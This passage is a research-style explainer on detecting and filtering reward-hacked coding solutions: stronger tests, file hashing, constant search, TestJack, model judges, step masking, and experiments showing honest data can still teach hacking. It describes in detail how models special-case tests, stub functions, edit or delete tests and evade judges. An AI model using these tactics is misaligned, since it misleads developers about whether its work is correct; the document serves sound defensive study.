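Better tests can detect code that fails outside the visible tests, including most stubs and special-cased programs, but they can't detect a copied fix.

### Four ways to strengthen the tests

The easiest option is to hide some of the existing tests from the solving model and accept only solutions that pass those too. A special-cased program contains only the expected values from the visible tests, so it will usually fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, from three commercial coding agents. No hard-coded solution to an unambiguous problem passed the hidden tests, but this is weak evidence because apparently only two hard-coded solutions had passed even the visible ones.

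Claude Code also wrote six "heuristic" solutions that passed the visible tests, and three of them also passed the hidden tests. Such a solution might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for all large ones. A few legitimate solutions failed one hidden test because they were slow or missed an edge case. These are false alarms when counting hacks, but a dataset builder would probably want to remove them anyway.

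Hidden tests taken from an existing suite also share its gaps. None of the three bracket tests contains an unbalanced string, so hiding one of them wouldn't catch the stub that always returns True.

A developer with a correct reference solution can generate new inputs and run the solution on them to get the expected outputs. *GenX* did this for the APPS dataset, using a model to propose the inputs, and increased the number of tests per problem from about 5 to 184. The expected outputs are correct with this method, but the inputs can still be poor.

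Suppose the developer tests the bracket programs on random strings of ten brackets. Only about one such string in 5,900 is balanced, so the right answer is almost always False. The special-cased program returns False for every string it doesn't recognise, and so it nearly always passes. These are the chances that each wrong program fails at least one of 100 tests:

| Program | 100 random strings | 50 random and 50 balanced strings |
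|---|---|---|
| Special-cased | 2% | 100% |
| Stub | 100% | 100% |
| Honest but wrong | 86% | 62% |

A property-based test needs no reference solution. It takes a rule that should hold for every input and checks it on many generated inputs. For example, putting round brackets around a balanced string should give another balanced string. The special-cased program fails this test, since it accepts `"()"` but not `"(())"`. The stub passes it, but fails a test of the rule that deleting the last bracket of a balanced string unbalances it. The counting program passes both tests and fails only if someone adds the rule that reversing a balanced string unbalances it. Property-based tests can therefore miss any hack that satisfies the rules they check.

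For some problems, such as those in Countdown-Code, an exact checker can verify any proposed answer. But if the answer is a program, the checker can only verify its outputs on the inputs tried, so a program that special-cases those inputs can still pass when they are few or predictable.

### How HardTestGen builds its tests

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, generated tests for about 26,600 competitive programming problems that already had correct human solutions. A language model, mainly GPT-4o, produces up to four types of input:

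1. **Direct:** the model writes ten small inputs in the style of the problem's examples.
2. **Random:** it writes a program that generates random valid inputs, which the pipeline runs 20 times.
3. **Stratified:** if the answers fall into categories such as Yes and No, it writes a separate generator for each category, and these replace the random one.
4. **Hacking:** it describes flawed solutions, works out where they would fail, and writes generators for those cases.

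Stratified inputs would solve the problem with random bracket strings, because half of the inputs would be balanced. Hacking inputs could catch the counting program if the model targeted that mistake by shuffling some balanced strings.

Another generated program discards invalid inputs. The pipeline then runs up to eight human-written solutions on the rest. If two agree on more than 90% of the inputs, their shared answers become the expected outputs. For about a quarter of the problems, the model also writes a custom judge, because comparing text would reject valid answers. One correct program for dividing two numbers failed the tests in TACO, an older training dataset, only because it printed a different number of decimal places.

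One problem in the evaluation shows why random inputs aren't enough. The task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill, given the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row. A model's solution simulated the walk from every starting square. It finishes in time on random heights, because each walk ends almost immediately, but times out on a steadily descending list.

This program is slow, but it doesn't game the tests. HardTestGen targets honest mistakes and inefficiency, and it catches special-casing mainly because the special cases don't cover the new inputs.

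### Self-training on verified and incorrect solutions

He et al. used these tests to choose training data for Qwen3-4B. The model made five attempts at each problem, and they selected 4,989 problems with at least one passing and one failing attempt. They then built three training sets, each with one attempt per problem. One set used passing attempts, one used failing attempts, and one used attempts chosen at random. They scored the resulting models on LiveCodeBench-105, a set of 105 problems from LiveCodeBench. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

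| Training data | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-4B) | 38.48% | 52.04% | 56.19% |
| About 5,000 verified solutions | 36.00% | 55.15% | 60.00% |
| About 5,000 random solutions | 32.75% | 50.85% | 57.14% |
| About 5,000 incorrect solutions | 34.00% | 48.42% | 54.92% |

Verified solutions gave the best result of the three sets at every k. But all three sets lowered pass@1, and the verified set's gain at pass@10 was only about four problems. Random solutions did worse than incorrect ones at pass@1, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

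The experiment measures coding ability, not hacking. He and colleagues didn't count special-cased programs in the training sets or in the students' answers. They also didn't train a student on solutions accepted by weaker tests, so the table can't show how much better HardTestGen is than those tests as an SFT filter.

In a reinforcement learning comparison using the same problems, training with TACO's tests lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@1 to 36.95%, while training with HardTestGen's tests raised it to 39.42%. Pass@10 was 57.14% with TACO's tests and 64.76% with HardTestGen's.

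### How often wrong solutions pass

In 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reported very high error rates among solutions that passed the tests in common datasets. DeepMind's researchers took 50 problems per dataset that a small model had solved and read one passing solution for each:

| Dataset | Passing solutions that were wrong |
|---|---|
| APPS | 60% |
| HumanEval | 30% |
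| CodeContests, original tests only | 62% |
| CodeContests, with added tests and problem filtering | 4% |

The researchers created the added tests by mutating existing inputs, for example by changing a number slightly. They kept a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions agreed on the output. They also dropped problems whose tests all expected the same answer, since a stub that always returned that answer could pass them.

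The 4% figure represents two wrong solutions out of 50, so the true rate could be about 13%. If solutions that are too slow also count as wrong, the figure rises to 46%. It also comes from the validation problems, which had an average of 190 generated tests each. The training problems had only 79, and the researchers didn't drop the poorly tested ones.

More recent results differ on how weak the CodeContests tests are. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (July 2026), Chambon, Zheng and colleagues reran known wrong human submissions in Python on 257 CodeContests problems. On average, 8.27% passed the original tests, and adding generated tests cut this to 2.11%. *CodeHacker* (2026) measured C++ submissions and found that, on problems with an ordinary judge, about 24% of wrong submissions passed the CodeContests tests and 16% passed TACO's. The language and the choice of problems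 may explain much of the gap between the two CodeContests results.

These newer figures give the share of wrong solutions that pass, whereas the 2022 figures give the share of passing solutions that are wrong. A dataset builder cares more about the latter, which also depends on how often the model solves the problem. He and colleagues measured it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on Codeforces problems, using the website's own verdicts as the truth:

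| Difficulty | Wrong among passes, CodeContests tests | TACO tests | HardTestGen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 36% | 29% | 7% |
| 3 | 76% | 69% | 52% |
| 4 | 93% | 90% | 50% |

Even with the strongest of these tests, half of the accepted solutions to the hardest problems were wrong. For GPT-4o, which solves more of these problems, 20% were wrong. Most of the errors are probably ordinary mistakes, including programs that run too slowly, so the table doesn't measure the share of hacks. But a filter that accepts so many wrong solutions could also accept hacks that work on most inputs.

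The website's verdicts can also be wrong. *Codehacks* (2025) reports that randomly generated tests exposed wrongly accepted human submissions on 43.1% of 939 problems from AtCoder, another contest site.

### Tests written by the model under training

Many problems have neither a good test suite nor a reference solution, so some developers have the model write its own tests. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), one model can write both the solution and the tests, and it trains on pairs in which the solution passes. The same misunderstanding can then appear in both. A model that treats bracket order as irrelevant might write the counting program and then a test that requires the program to accept `")("` as balanced.

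In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) planted a misunderstanding of this kind by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote small tasks with programs to solve them, predicted the outputs, and trained on predictions that matched an answer key.

When the answer key came from running the model's own program, it contained the misreading on all 431 relevant tasks checked at the start of one run. After three rounds of training, the model answered correctly in at most 3% of samples on held-out questions where the misreading mattered. The figure was between 23% and 58% when the original model, without the planted error, wrote the program for the key.

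Having someone else write the tests therefore helps, but Chauhan and colleagues already knew that their test writer didn't share the error. A developer who uses a second model can't be sure of this, especially if both models learned from similar data. The corrected model also made a new mistake when the limit itself was missing from the list, a case that almost never appeared in the training tasks. Independent tests still need to cover such neighbouring cases.

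Models can also learn to write tests that are too easy. If a model is rewarded whenever its solution passes its own tests, the simplest way to get the reward is to write a test that accepts everything. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call this "permissiveness collapse". They instead reward a test for how much its pattern of passes and failures reveals about which programs are correct. A test gets no reward if every program passes it, because it then reveals nothing, or if it mostly passes wrong programs, even though those results are informative.

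The method raised pass@1 by an average of 5.8 points for a 7B model and 7.1 points for a 14B model across five benchmarks. But it needs a trusted measure of correctness during training, so it can't fully replace trusted tests.

Other remedies need less outside information. In its self-play experiments, *Code-A1* (2026) hides the candidate solution from the model that writes the tests, so the model can't tailor them to that solution's bugs. Hiding the solution also makes the tests worse at finding specific flaws, and the paper's main method uses a separate test-writing model. *CoSPlay* (2026), which improves answers after training, replaces tests that don't distinguish between candidate programs. It also rewrites tests that only a few programs pass, in case a program and a test share an error. It doesn't simply delete tests that every program fails, because they may have exposed a shared bug.

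He and colleagues had a model write a slow brute-force solution to use as the reference. A brute-force program is easier to get right than an efficient one, and it is less likely to repeat the same coding error. On 165 AtCoder problems, the resulting tests accepted 17.67% of wrong solutions, compared with 32.49% for AceCoder, where a model writes the inputs and outputs together. Both methods wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of correct solutions. But a brute-force program based on a misreading of the problem would still give wrong expected outputs.

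### What remains after filtering

Let c be the fraction of passing hacks that the new tests catch and f the fraction of correct solutions that they wrongly reject. The new tests then change the odds that an accepted solution is a hack as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\frac{1-c}{1-f}$$

Take hidden tests with c = 0.9 and f = 0.03, and the problems from the earlier table with a 2% hack rate. At an honest solve rate of 0.05, the hidden tests cut the 18 passing hacks per 1,000 samples to 1.8 on average and the 49 correct solutions to 47.5, so the hack share falls from 27% to about 4%. At a solve rate of 0.01, they leave the same 1.8 hacks but only 9.5 correct solutions:

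| Honest solve rate | Hack share before | After, f = 3% | After, f = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 65% | 16% | 23% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tests would have to catch about 98% of the hacks to bring the 65% share down to 4%. Adding a second suite that also catches 90% may not be enough, because both suites could miss the same hacks.

The last column of the table is plausible. HardTestGen's tests wrongly rejected 44% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's correct solutions at the third difficulty level on Codeforces, but less than 5% at the two easier levels. They rejected none at the hardest level, where the model probably had very few correct solutions. For GPT-4o, they wrongly rejected less than 2% of correct solutions at the two easier levels, 11.5% at the third, and 5.7% at the hardest.

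Chambon and colleagues also found that stronger tests can reject correct solutions. Their added tests lowered the average pass rate of supposedly correct human solutions from 99.99% to 89.98%, and on 20 of the 257 problems it fell by more than 50 percentage points. The team measured this before removing bad tests. Some of the failing solutions also had real bugs that the original tests had missed, so only part of the drop comes from rejecting correct solutions.

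Invalid inputs and problems with several valid answers cause many of the wrongful rejections. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, some solutions listed as correct failed the dataset's own tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) improved accuracy with a rebuilt suite a quarter the size of the original, so removing bad tests can matter more than adding new ones.

### Dropping problems with untrustworthy solutions

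If the model never solves a problem honestly, a developer who samples until something passes will still end up with a hack, unless the stronger tests catch every hack. Tests that miss some only increase the average number of attempts this takes, from 56 to about 556.

In the imaginary set of 1,000 problems, this sampling policy gave a hack share of 23%. The hidden tests from the example lower it only to about 12%, and nearly all the remaining hacks come from the 200 hardest problems. Dropping those problems reduces the share to about 1%, but it also removes about 84 correct solutions. These are solutions to problems that the model solves once in 100 honest attempts, and they may be some of the most useful examples in the dataset.

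Limiting the number of attempts is a milder option. With ten attempts per problem, adding the hidden tests cuts the chance that an unsolvable problem contributes a hack from about 17% to 2%. The developer doesn't have to know which problems are unsolvable, but would still lose many of the hard problems the model can occasionally solve.

Chambon and colleagues drop a problem if more than 5% of the known wrong solutions still pass after they add tests, or if more than a quarter of the supposedly correct solutions fail. They also require a minimum number of correct solutions per problem. These filters reduced their set from 3,928 problems to 3,061. They warn that strict filtering can bias the remaining set toward easier problems.

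For SFT data, it seems right to drop a problem when its tests accept many known wrong solutions or the model passes it extremely rarely, because training on a hack may teach the student to cheat when stuck. Dropping the problem only means that the student learns nothing from it. If the problem is valuable enough to keep, the developer can inspect its few accepted solutions by hand.

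## Checking the code and the trajectory as well as the result

A developer who reads accepted solutions can notice things that a test doesn't measure, such as a suspicious constant or a rewritten test file. Simple programs and model judges can do much of this reading across a whole dataset. It makes sense to run the checks that need the least compute first, so that the others have fewer solutions to examine.

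### Comparing protected files

The developer starts by listing the files that an agent has no good reason to change, such as the existing tests, the scripts that run them, and settings files like `conftest.py`. A program records a hash of each file before the run and compares it with a new hash afterwards. SWE-ZERO's rule against touching the maintainers' test files is a narrower version of this check.

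Comparing only the first and last versions misses any edit that the agent later reverses, even though the edit stays in the trajectory. Taking a fingerprint after every step catches these edits.

An agent can change a test file without cheating. *EvilGenie* flagged any edit to its test files, and Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the flag in six runs by deleting the test script. Its solution was correct in all six, and it probably deleted the script out of a habit of cleaning up test files it had created itself. A benchmark should count these runs as false alarms. A dataset builder might still drop them, because a student model trained on them could learn to delete tests.

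### Searching for constants taken from the tests

Next, a program extracts the strings and numbers from the submitted code and searches the tests, including hidden ones, for the same values. The hard-coded version of `parse_minutes` contains `"1h30m"` and 90, which both appear in the maintainers' test.

Code that doesn't game the tests can produce matches too. A correct parser contains the number 60, which might also appear in a test. A match on a long string or an unusual number is much better evidence of gaming than a match on a common constant, so the developer can rank the matches by rarity and review only the top ones.

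The search is easy to evade, even by accident. This version contains neither `"1h30m"` nor 90:

```python
def parse_minutes(text):
    if len(text) == 5 and "h" in text:
        return 60 + 30
    ...                      # the old, broken code
```

### Changing the special-cased inputs

A small change to the input exposes both versions:

```python
assert parse_minutes("1h31m") == 91
assert parse_minutes("2h30m") == 150
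```

Ordinary hidden tests might include such inputs by luck, but these tests target a particular suspicious branch. The developer can get the right answers by running the maintainers' fix. If there is no fix, checking a simple relation can be enough, for example, that adding a minute to the text adds one to the result.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task was to handle conflicts when moving readers' notes from one book record to another, and to report how many notes had failed to move. The official test contained only one conflict, and GPT-5.6 Sol's patch returned the constant 1.

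This patch edited no tests, and the number 1 is too common for searching for constants to help. Varying the number of conflicts exposed the problem immediately. Another test showed that a single conflict made the patch abandon the whole update, including notes that could have been moved. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the model cheated deliberately, because the task description mentioned "one failure". The code is wrong either way, so a filter should reject it.

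### TestJack's checklist

TestJack automates this kind of investigation with an agent based on GPT-5.5. The agent builds three copies of the repository, one with the patch under review, one with the reference solution, and one with neither. Official tests that pass on the third copy provide no evidence for the patch. The agent then splits the task description into separate requirements, finds code in the patch that the official tests never run, and works through seven detectors:

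| Detector | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|
| Hard-coded expectations | values in the patch that also appear in the tests |
| Special-cased inputs | branches for exactly the tested inputs, with a wrong general case |
| Test detection | code that checks whether a test is running, or reads the test files |
| Harness tampering | changes that make wrong values compare as equal or turn failures into passes |
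| Imitated errors | a catch-all handler that raises the error the tests expect, whatever went wrong |
| Partial stubs | working versions of the functions the tests call, with other required functions missing |
| Intent in the transcript | for example, reading a test and then writing a matching constant |

Yao and colleagues allow the last detector only as supporting evidence. To reject a patch, the agent must write a test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second agent then checks that the task description requires the tested behaviour.

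TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%). The rejection rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to over half on one small benchmark. The rejected patches include ordinary mistakes, so the rate doesn't measure how often models hack. For example, one patch for a music server relied on a database column that it never created. TestJack can also miss hacks that leave the code correct, such as copied fixes.

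The full audit is expensive, at roughly $9 per passing run on three of the five benchmarks, based on the published costs. A cheaper version audits a few runs per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. It found 72.4% of the bad runs that the full audit found, for about 15% of the cost, but the full audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. Yao and colleagues blame this mainly on unclear task descriptions. On one task, a reused test failed all 30 runs because it required one of two reasonable interpretations. A developer who reuses tests should be suspicious of any test that rejects every run.

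### Asking a model to judge the code

A model judge can check a solution without running any code. *EvilGenie* gave each judge the problem and the final solution file, and the judge classified the solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. On the nine ambiguous problems, it raised two false alarms and missed two hacks, though most of these errors were debatable.

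These results cover 308 solutions with only 12 confirmed hacks or similar cases, so they can't establish a low miss rate. People reviewed the solutions that at least one method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest. A hack that every method missed would probably not appear in the count.

The solutions were also short, single-file programs, which are much easier to judge than a patch spread across a large repository. A judge that sees only the final code can't determine whether the agent edited a test or copied the fix.

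### Asking a model to judge the whole trajectory

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on full trajectories. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 trajectories, 249 of them honest, with an average of 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, with instructions to make the hacks subtle and to make some honest runs look suspicious. Three software engineers reviewed the trajectories and accepted about 81%. The hacks fall into 54 types, including test edits and special-casing but also less relevant ones such as filling code with comments.

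Judges evaluated either one trajectory at a time or a group of five or ten. GPT-5.2 had the best score in both settings, 45% for single trajectories and 63% when it could compare several. When judging one trajectory at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest one, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points with groups of ten.

These scores are not the percentage of hacks caught, although the paper sometimes describes them that way. They are macro F1 scores, which average a judge's performance on hacks and on honest runs. On TRACE's mix of trajectories, a judge that flagged nothing would score about 33% and a coin toss about 50%. A score of 63% could describe either of these judges:

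| | Hacks caught | Honest runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious judge | 35% | 0% |
| Suspicious judge | 63% | 37% |

A dataset builder therefore needs the two error rates separately.

Comparison worked best when most runs in the group were honest. This makes it harder to use for filtering, because nearly all the accepted runs on a very hard problem may be hacks. A developer could add honest runs from easier problems to the group for the judge to compare against.

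Judges often excused a hack because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had admitted the shortcut. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering, even after Deshpande and colleagues made the prompt more specific. The judges were better at identifying the type of hack when it involved manipulating tests than when it involved leaked information or misused tools, a group that probably includes copied fixes.

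Adding more judges may help less than hoped. The three best models agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as one model agreed with itself across repeated runs. Given their low scores, they almost certainly made many of the same mistakes. These were leading models in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### What an imperfect judge does to the hack share

In the illustrative problem with an honest solve rate of 1%, hidden tests lowered the hack share from 65% to 16%. Suppose a judge then catches 80% of the remaining hacks and wrongly flags 5% of the honest solutions. Using the same formula as for stronger tests,

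$$\text{odds after} = \frac{0.16}{0.84}\times\frac{1-0.80}{1-0.05}\approx 0.04$$

so the hack share falls to about 4%. If TRACE's results carried over, the cautious judge in the table would lower it only to 11%. The suspicious judge would lower it to 10%, at the cost of more than a third of the honest solutions.

The 80% must apply to hacks that have already passed the hidden tests, and these hacks are likely to be harder to spot. If the judge catches only half of them, the share falls to about 9%.

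If 2% of solutions to easy problems are hacks, the same judge flags three honest solutions for every hack. Dropping all the flagged solutions does little harm, because easy problems have plenty of honest ones. On hard problems, a person could review the flagged solutions and restore the honest ones.

### Selecting for hacks that the judge misses

Filtering changes the mix of hacks in the dataset as well as their number. Suppose 80% of the hacks are obvious and the judge catches 95% of them, while the other 20% are disguised and the judge catches 20% of them. The judge then catches 80% of all hacks, but disguised hacks make up 80% of those that remain.

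In expert iteration, a student that copied this mix would produce mostly disguised hacks in the next round. The judge would catch 35% of the hacks in the second round and 21% in the third, even though it was no worse at detecting either kind. Ward and colleagues' student made a similar shift when it stopped using the one hack their monitor could detect.

On the unsolvable problem, adding the judge to the hidden tests raises the average number of attempts before a hack gets through from about 556 to about 2,800. Hacks can still get through with enough attempts, so limiting attempts is still worthwhile.

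The developer still has to hand-check a random sample of the solutions the judge accepted, because reviewing only the flagged ones reveals the judge's false alarms but not the hacks it missed.

### Selecting trajectories by the evidence they gather

Some methods judge whether an agent's process was sound, without searching for particular hacks. *From Patches to Trajectories* uses the maintainers' fix to work out what an agent would need to discover before it could write the fix. For `parse_minutes`, this might include reproducing the wrong answer and finding that the function ignores everything after the hour. One model proposes these facts and milestones, and another removes any that an agent could find only by knowing the fix. The remaining ones form a graph showing which discoveries depend on others.

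The progress score for step t is

$$\text{progress}_t = \frac{\text{new items established at step } t}{\max(1,\ \text{items available before step } t)}$$

An item is available once the agent has established everything that item depends on. A step scores zero if it establishes any item before that item is available, for example by making an edit before the agent has found the cause of the bug.

A teacher that can't see the fix proposes several ten-step continuations. The software can also rewrite one step in a proposal to pursue a missing item. The software then picks the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps its first half and repeats the process. The finished trajectory enters the dataset only if its patch passes the tests.

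The largest gain was for a student built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher:

| Training data | Resolved on SWE-bench Verified | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed the tests | 39.6% | $0.92 |
| The same runs, without loss on steps that caused tool errors | 40.6% | $0.95 |
| Curated runs, as many as in the first row | 42.4% | $0.85 |
| All curated runs | 50.4% | $0.78 |

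Most of the 10.8-point gain came from having more trajectories, because the method produced successful runs on tasks that the teacher had failed. With equal amounts of data, the gain was 2.8 points. A single difference of that size could be chance, since Slinko and colleagues saw two evaluation runs of the same model differ by up to 4.8 points. But the curated data gave better results in all eight such comparisons across students, teachers and benchmarks.

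Rewritten steps can leak the answer. A step written with the help of the full graph might mention a file the agent has never opened, and showing that graph to a solver raised the solver's success rate from about 30% to over 90%. The method therefore rejects rewritten steps that refer to anything the agent hasn't seen or make unsupported claims. Removing this check lowered the student's score from 50.4% to 43.2%.

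The experiments didn't measure hacking. An agent that found the fix in the version history and immediately copied it would probably get a progress score of zero for that step. But if no continuation makes enough progress, the method keeps the best one. The stricter check on unsupported claims applies only to rewritten steps, so the method could still keep a teacher's own hack.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version of the idea in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. A judge that can see the fix chooses between possible next steps, or between longer segments, by scoring them on following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning and avoiding errors. The final patch must also pass the tests. The paper reports that this produced a better student than selection by test results alone.

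None of the four criteria specifically prohibits test edits or hard-coding, though a developer could add one that does. The judge compares segments, but the test result alone decides between the final ones, so the judge could completely miss a hack in the last few steps.

### Masking bad steps

Slinko and colleagues' Step Rejection Fine-Tuning keeps a flawed trajectory but stops the student from learning its bad steps. It gives each step t a weight w_t in the SFT loss:

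$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t w_t \sum_j \log p(a_{t,j} \mid \text{everything before it})$$

Here a_{t,j} is the j-th token of the agent's action at step t. A harmful step gets a weight of 0 and every other step gets 1. The harmful step stays in the student's context, so the student can still learn how the agent recovered from it.

Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the steps, and 5,000 trajectories cost $660. The students had these scores on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over seven evaluation runs:

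| Training data | Resolved |
|---|---|
| 5,000 resolved and 5,000 unresolved runs, no masking | 28.5% |
| The resolved runs only (ordinary rejection sampling) | 30.9% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in unresolved runs | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4% |

Masking the unresolved runs beat ordinary rejection sampling by 1.3 points.

This recipe would do nothing about hacks that pass the tests, because those are in resolved runs, which the successful version leaves unmasked. Masking steps in resolved runs as well gave a worse student, perhaps because the labels were unreliable. On 444 steps labelled by hand, the model caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it labelled harmful were not. Missing some ordinary errors may be tolerable, but missing hacks may not be, since about 187 of them were enough to teach some students to cheat in Countdown-Code.

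Hacks also differ from errors in what follows them. The agent often notices an error and fixes it, which is useful for the student to learn, but after a successful hack it usually runs the tests and announces that the problem is solved. If the developer masks only the hack, the student still trains on those later steps and could learn to report success after cheating. It also still trains on the planning before the hack.

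Masking seems reasonable when the agent tried a hack that achieved nothing and then solved the task honestly, for example when it searched for the fix, found nothing and debugged the code itself. Masking could also work for an unnecessary test edit if the patch passes the original tests and no later step relies on the edit. Developers should discard any run that passed because of a hack. Slinko and colleagues didn't test any of these cases.

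### Which checks can catch which hacks

In this table, "yes" means that the hack leaves evidence where the check looks. A model judge may still overlook it.

| Hack | File comparison | Constant search | Changed inputs | Judge reads the source code | Judge reads the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-cased inputs | no | often | yes | yes | yes |
| Stub | no | rarely | yes, if the right answer changes | yes | yes |
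| Code that detects or reads the tests | no | no | yes, outside the test harness | yes | yes |
| Edited or deleted test | yes | no | only if the code is also wrong | no | yes |
| Changed test settings | yes, if the file is protected | no | only if the code is also wrong | no | yes |
| Fix copied from history or online | no | no | no | no | yes, if the record shows the source |
| Fix recalled from memory | no | no | no | no | only if the agent mentions it |
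| Failed hack, then an honest solution | only if a protected file changed | no | no | no | yes |

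## What the student still learns after the hacks are removed

Training on a dataset can make a student hack more even when the developer's checks work perfectly and every solution left in the dataset is honest. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner produced this result on purpose in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post from August 2025.

### Training on 146 honest solutions

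They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with the tests in the prompt. One test for each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing. For example, one test required the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. The experiment had three steps:

1. They sampled ten solutions per problem under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. It told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the wrong ones, and that it would otherwise get no reward. Under this prompt, 28% of the solutions were hacks.
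2. An AI judge labelled the hacks, and they kept one honest solution for each problem that had any. This left 146 solutions.
3. They deleted the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them.

After fine-tuning on honest solutions with the system prompt removed, the model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the system prompt was left in the training examples, hacking fell.

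Missed hacks probably don't explain the effect. Azarbal read many of the samples, searched for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed. The team had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked either an honest program or a special-cased one, so nobody needed a judge to tell them apart.

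The post also reports that these honest solutions caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. This baseline is probably low, because the examples in the ordinary training still included the prompt asking for hacks, which would weaken their effect as inoculation prompting does. Training on hacks with the prompt deleted caused the most hacking.

A pass-only filter would have rejected all 146 of these solutions, because each fails the incorrect test. The experiment shows that honest solutions can teach hacking, but not how often ordinary datasets do.

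### Reasoning about the tests

Each example contained the model's reasoning as well as its program. Azarbal and colleagues found that the model mentioned the tests in 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as incorrect in 20%. In one trace, the model planned to satisfy the tests by returning the first of three numbers in certain cases, but it then wrote a correct program that returned the largest. Most traces were less suspicious. The team chose ten at random and considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

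SFT trains the student on the plan as well as the program. As in inoculation prompting, it changes the model most when the text is unlikely under the training prompt. A plan to satisfy a wrong test is fairly likely under a prompt that requires passing tests but unlikely without it, while the honest program is probably likely in both cases. This could explain why training on the honest programs didn't cancel out the effect of training on the plans.

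The results on other models fit this explanation. The team trained several OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, again without the system prompt. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates. A model that often plans around the tests learns little from more such plans, and more from the honest program at the end, which it was less likely to produce. In every model, though, deleting the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

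### The dispute over the cause

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the reasoning. Turner connects this explanation to his broader view that training reinforces the computations that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. But the experiment doesn't establish this stronger claim, since training could make the same words more likely through a different computation.

One commenter on the post suggested that the filter might be responsible. If it removes the problems where hacking is easy, the dataset may over-represent problems where the model talks about hacking but doesn't do it. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. The chance of getting at least one honest solution is about 65% for a problem with a 90% hack rate, but only about 10% for one with a 99% hack rate.

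A third possibility is that the solutions carried subtle statistical patterns that only a closely related model can pick up. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini's solutions also affected other OpenAI models. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so such patterns may have contributed.

Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would help show why hacking rises. If hacking no longer rose, the reasoning would be the likely cause. If it still rose in GPT-4o-mini but not in the other models, hidden patterns would be more plausible. Azarbal agreed that this test would be very informative, but the post doesn't include it. She also predicted that choosing solutions whose reasoning doesn't mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models.

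The team confirmed the effect only on this coding task and its multiple-choice version. They say this effect is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. They didn't run reinforcement learning afterwards, so it is unclear whether RLVR would amplify the habit or whether a penalty for hacks would remove it.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the transfer of a teacher model's trait to a student through data that don't show the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything except numbers and fine-tune a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

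Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace this to a single direction in the model's internal activations. They write h for the activations and average over many prompts x:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

The system prompt shifts the teacher along this direction whatever the teacher is writing, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The student learns a similar shift because this helps it predict those numbers, and the shift also makes the student prefer cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

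The mechanism also explains why the trait rarely passes between different models, since they represent the same idea along different directions. For example, adding OLMo's own direction to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen, a different model.

Azarbal's experiment met both main conditions, since the teacher was shifted by a system prompt and the student began as the same model. Deleting the hacks leaves this shift in all the remaining solutions. However, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually require tens of thousands of examples, far more than 146. But honest code with reasoning about tests is much closer to the trait than random numbers are, so fewer examples may be enough to transfer the trait.

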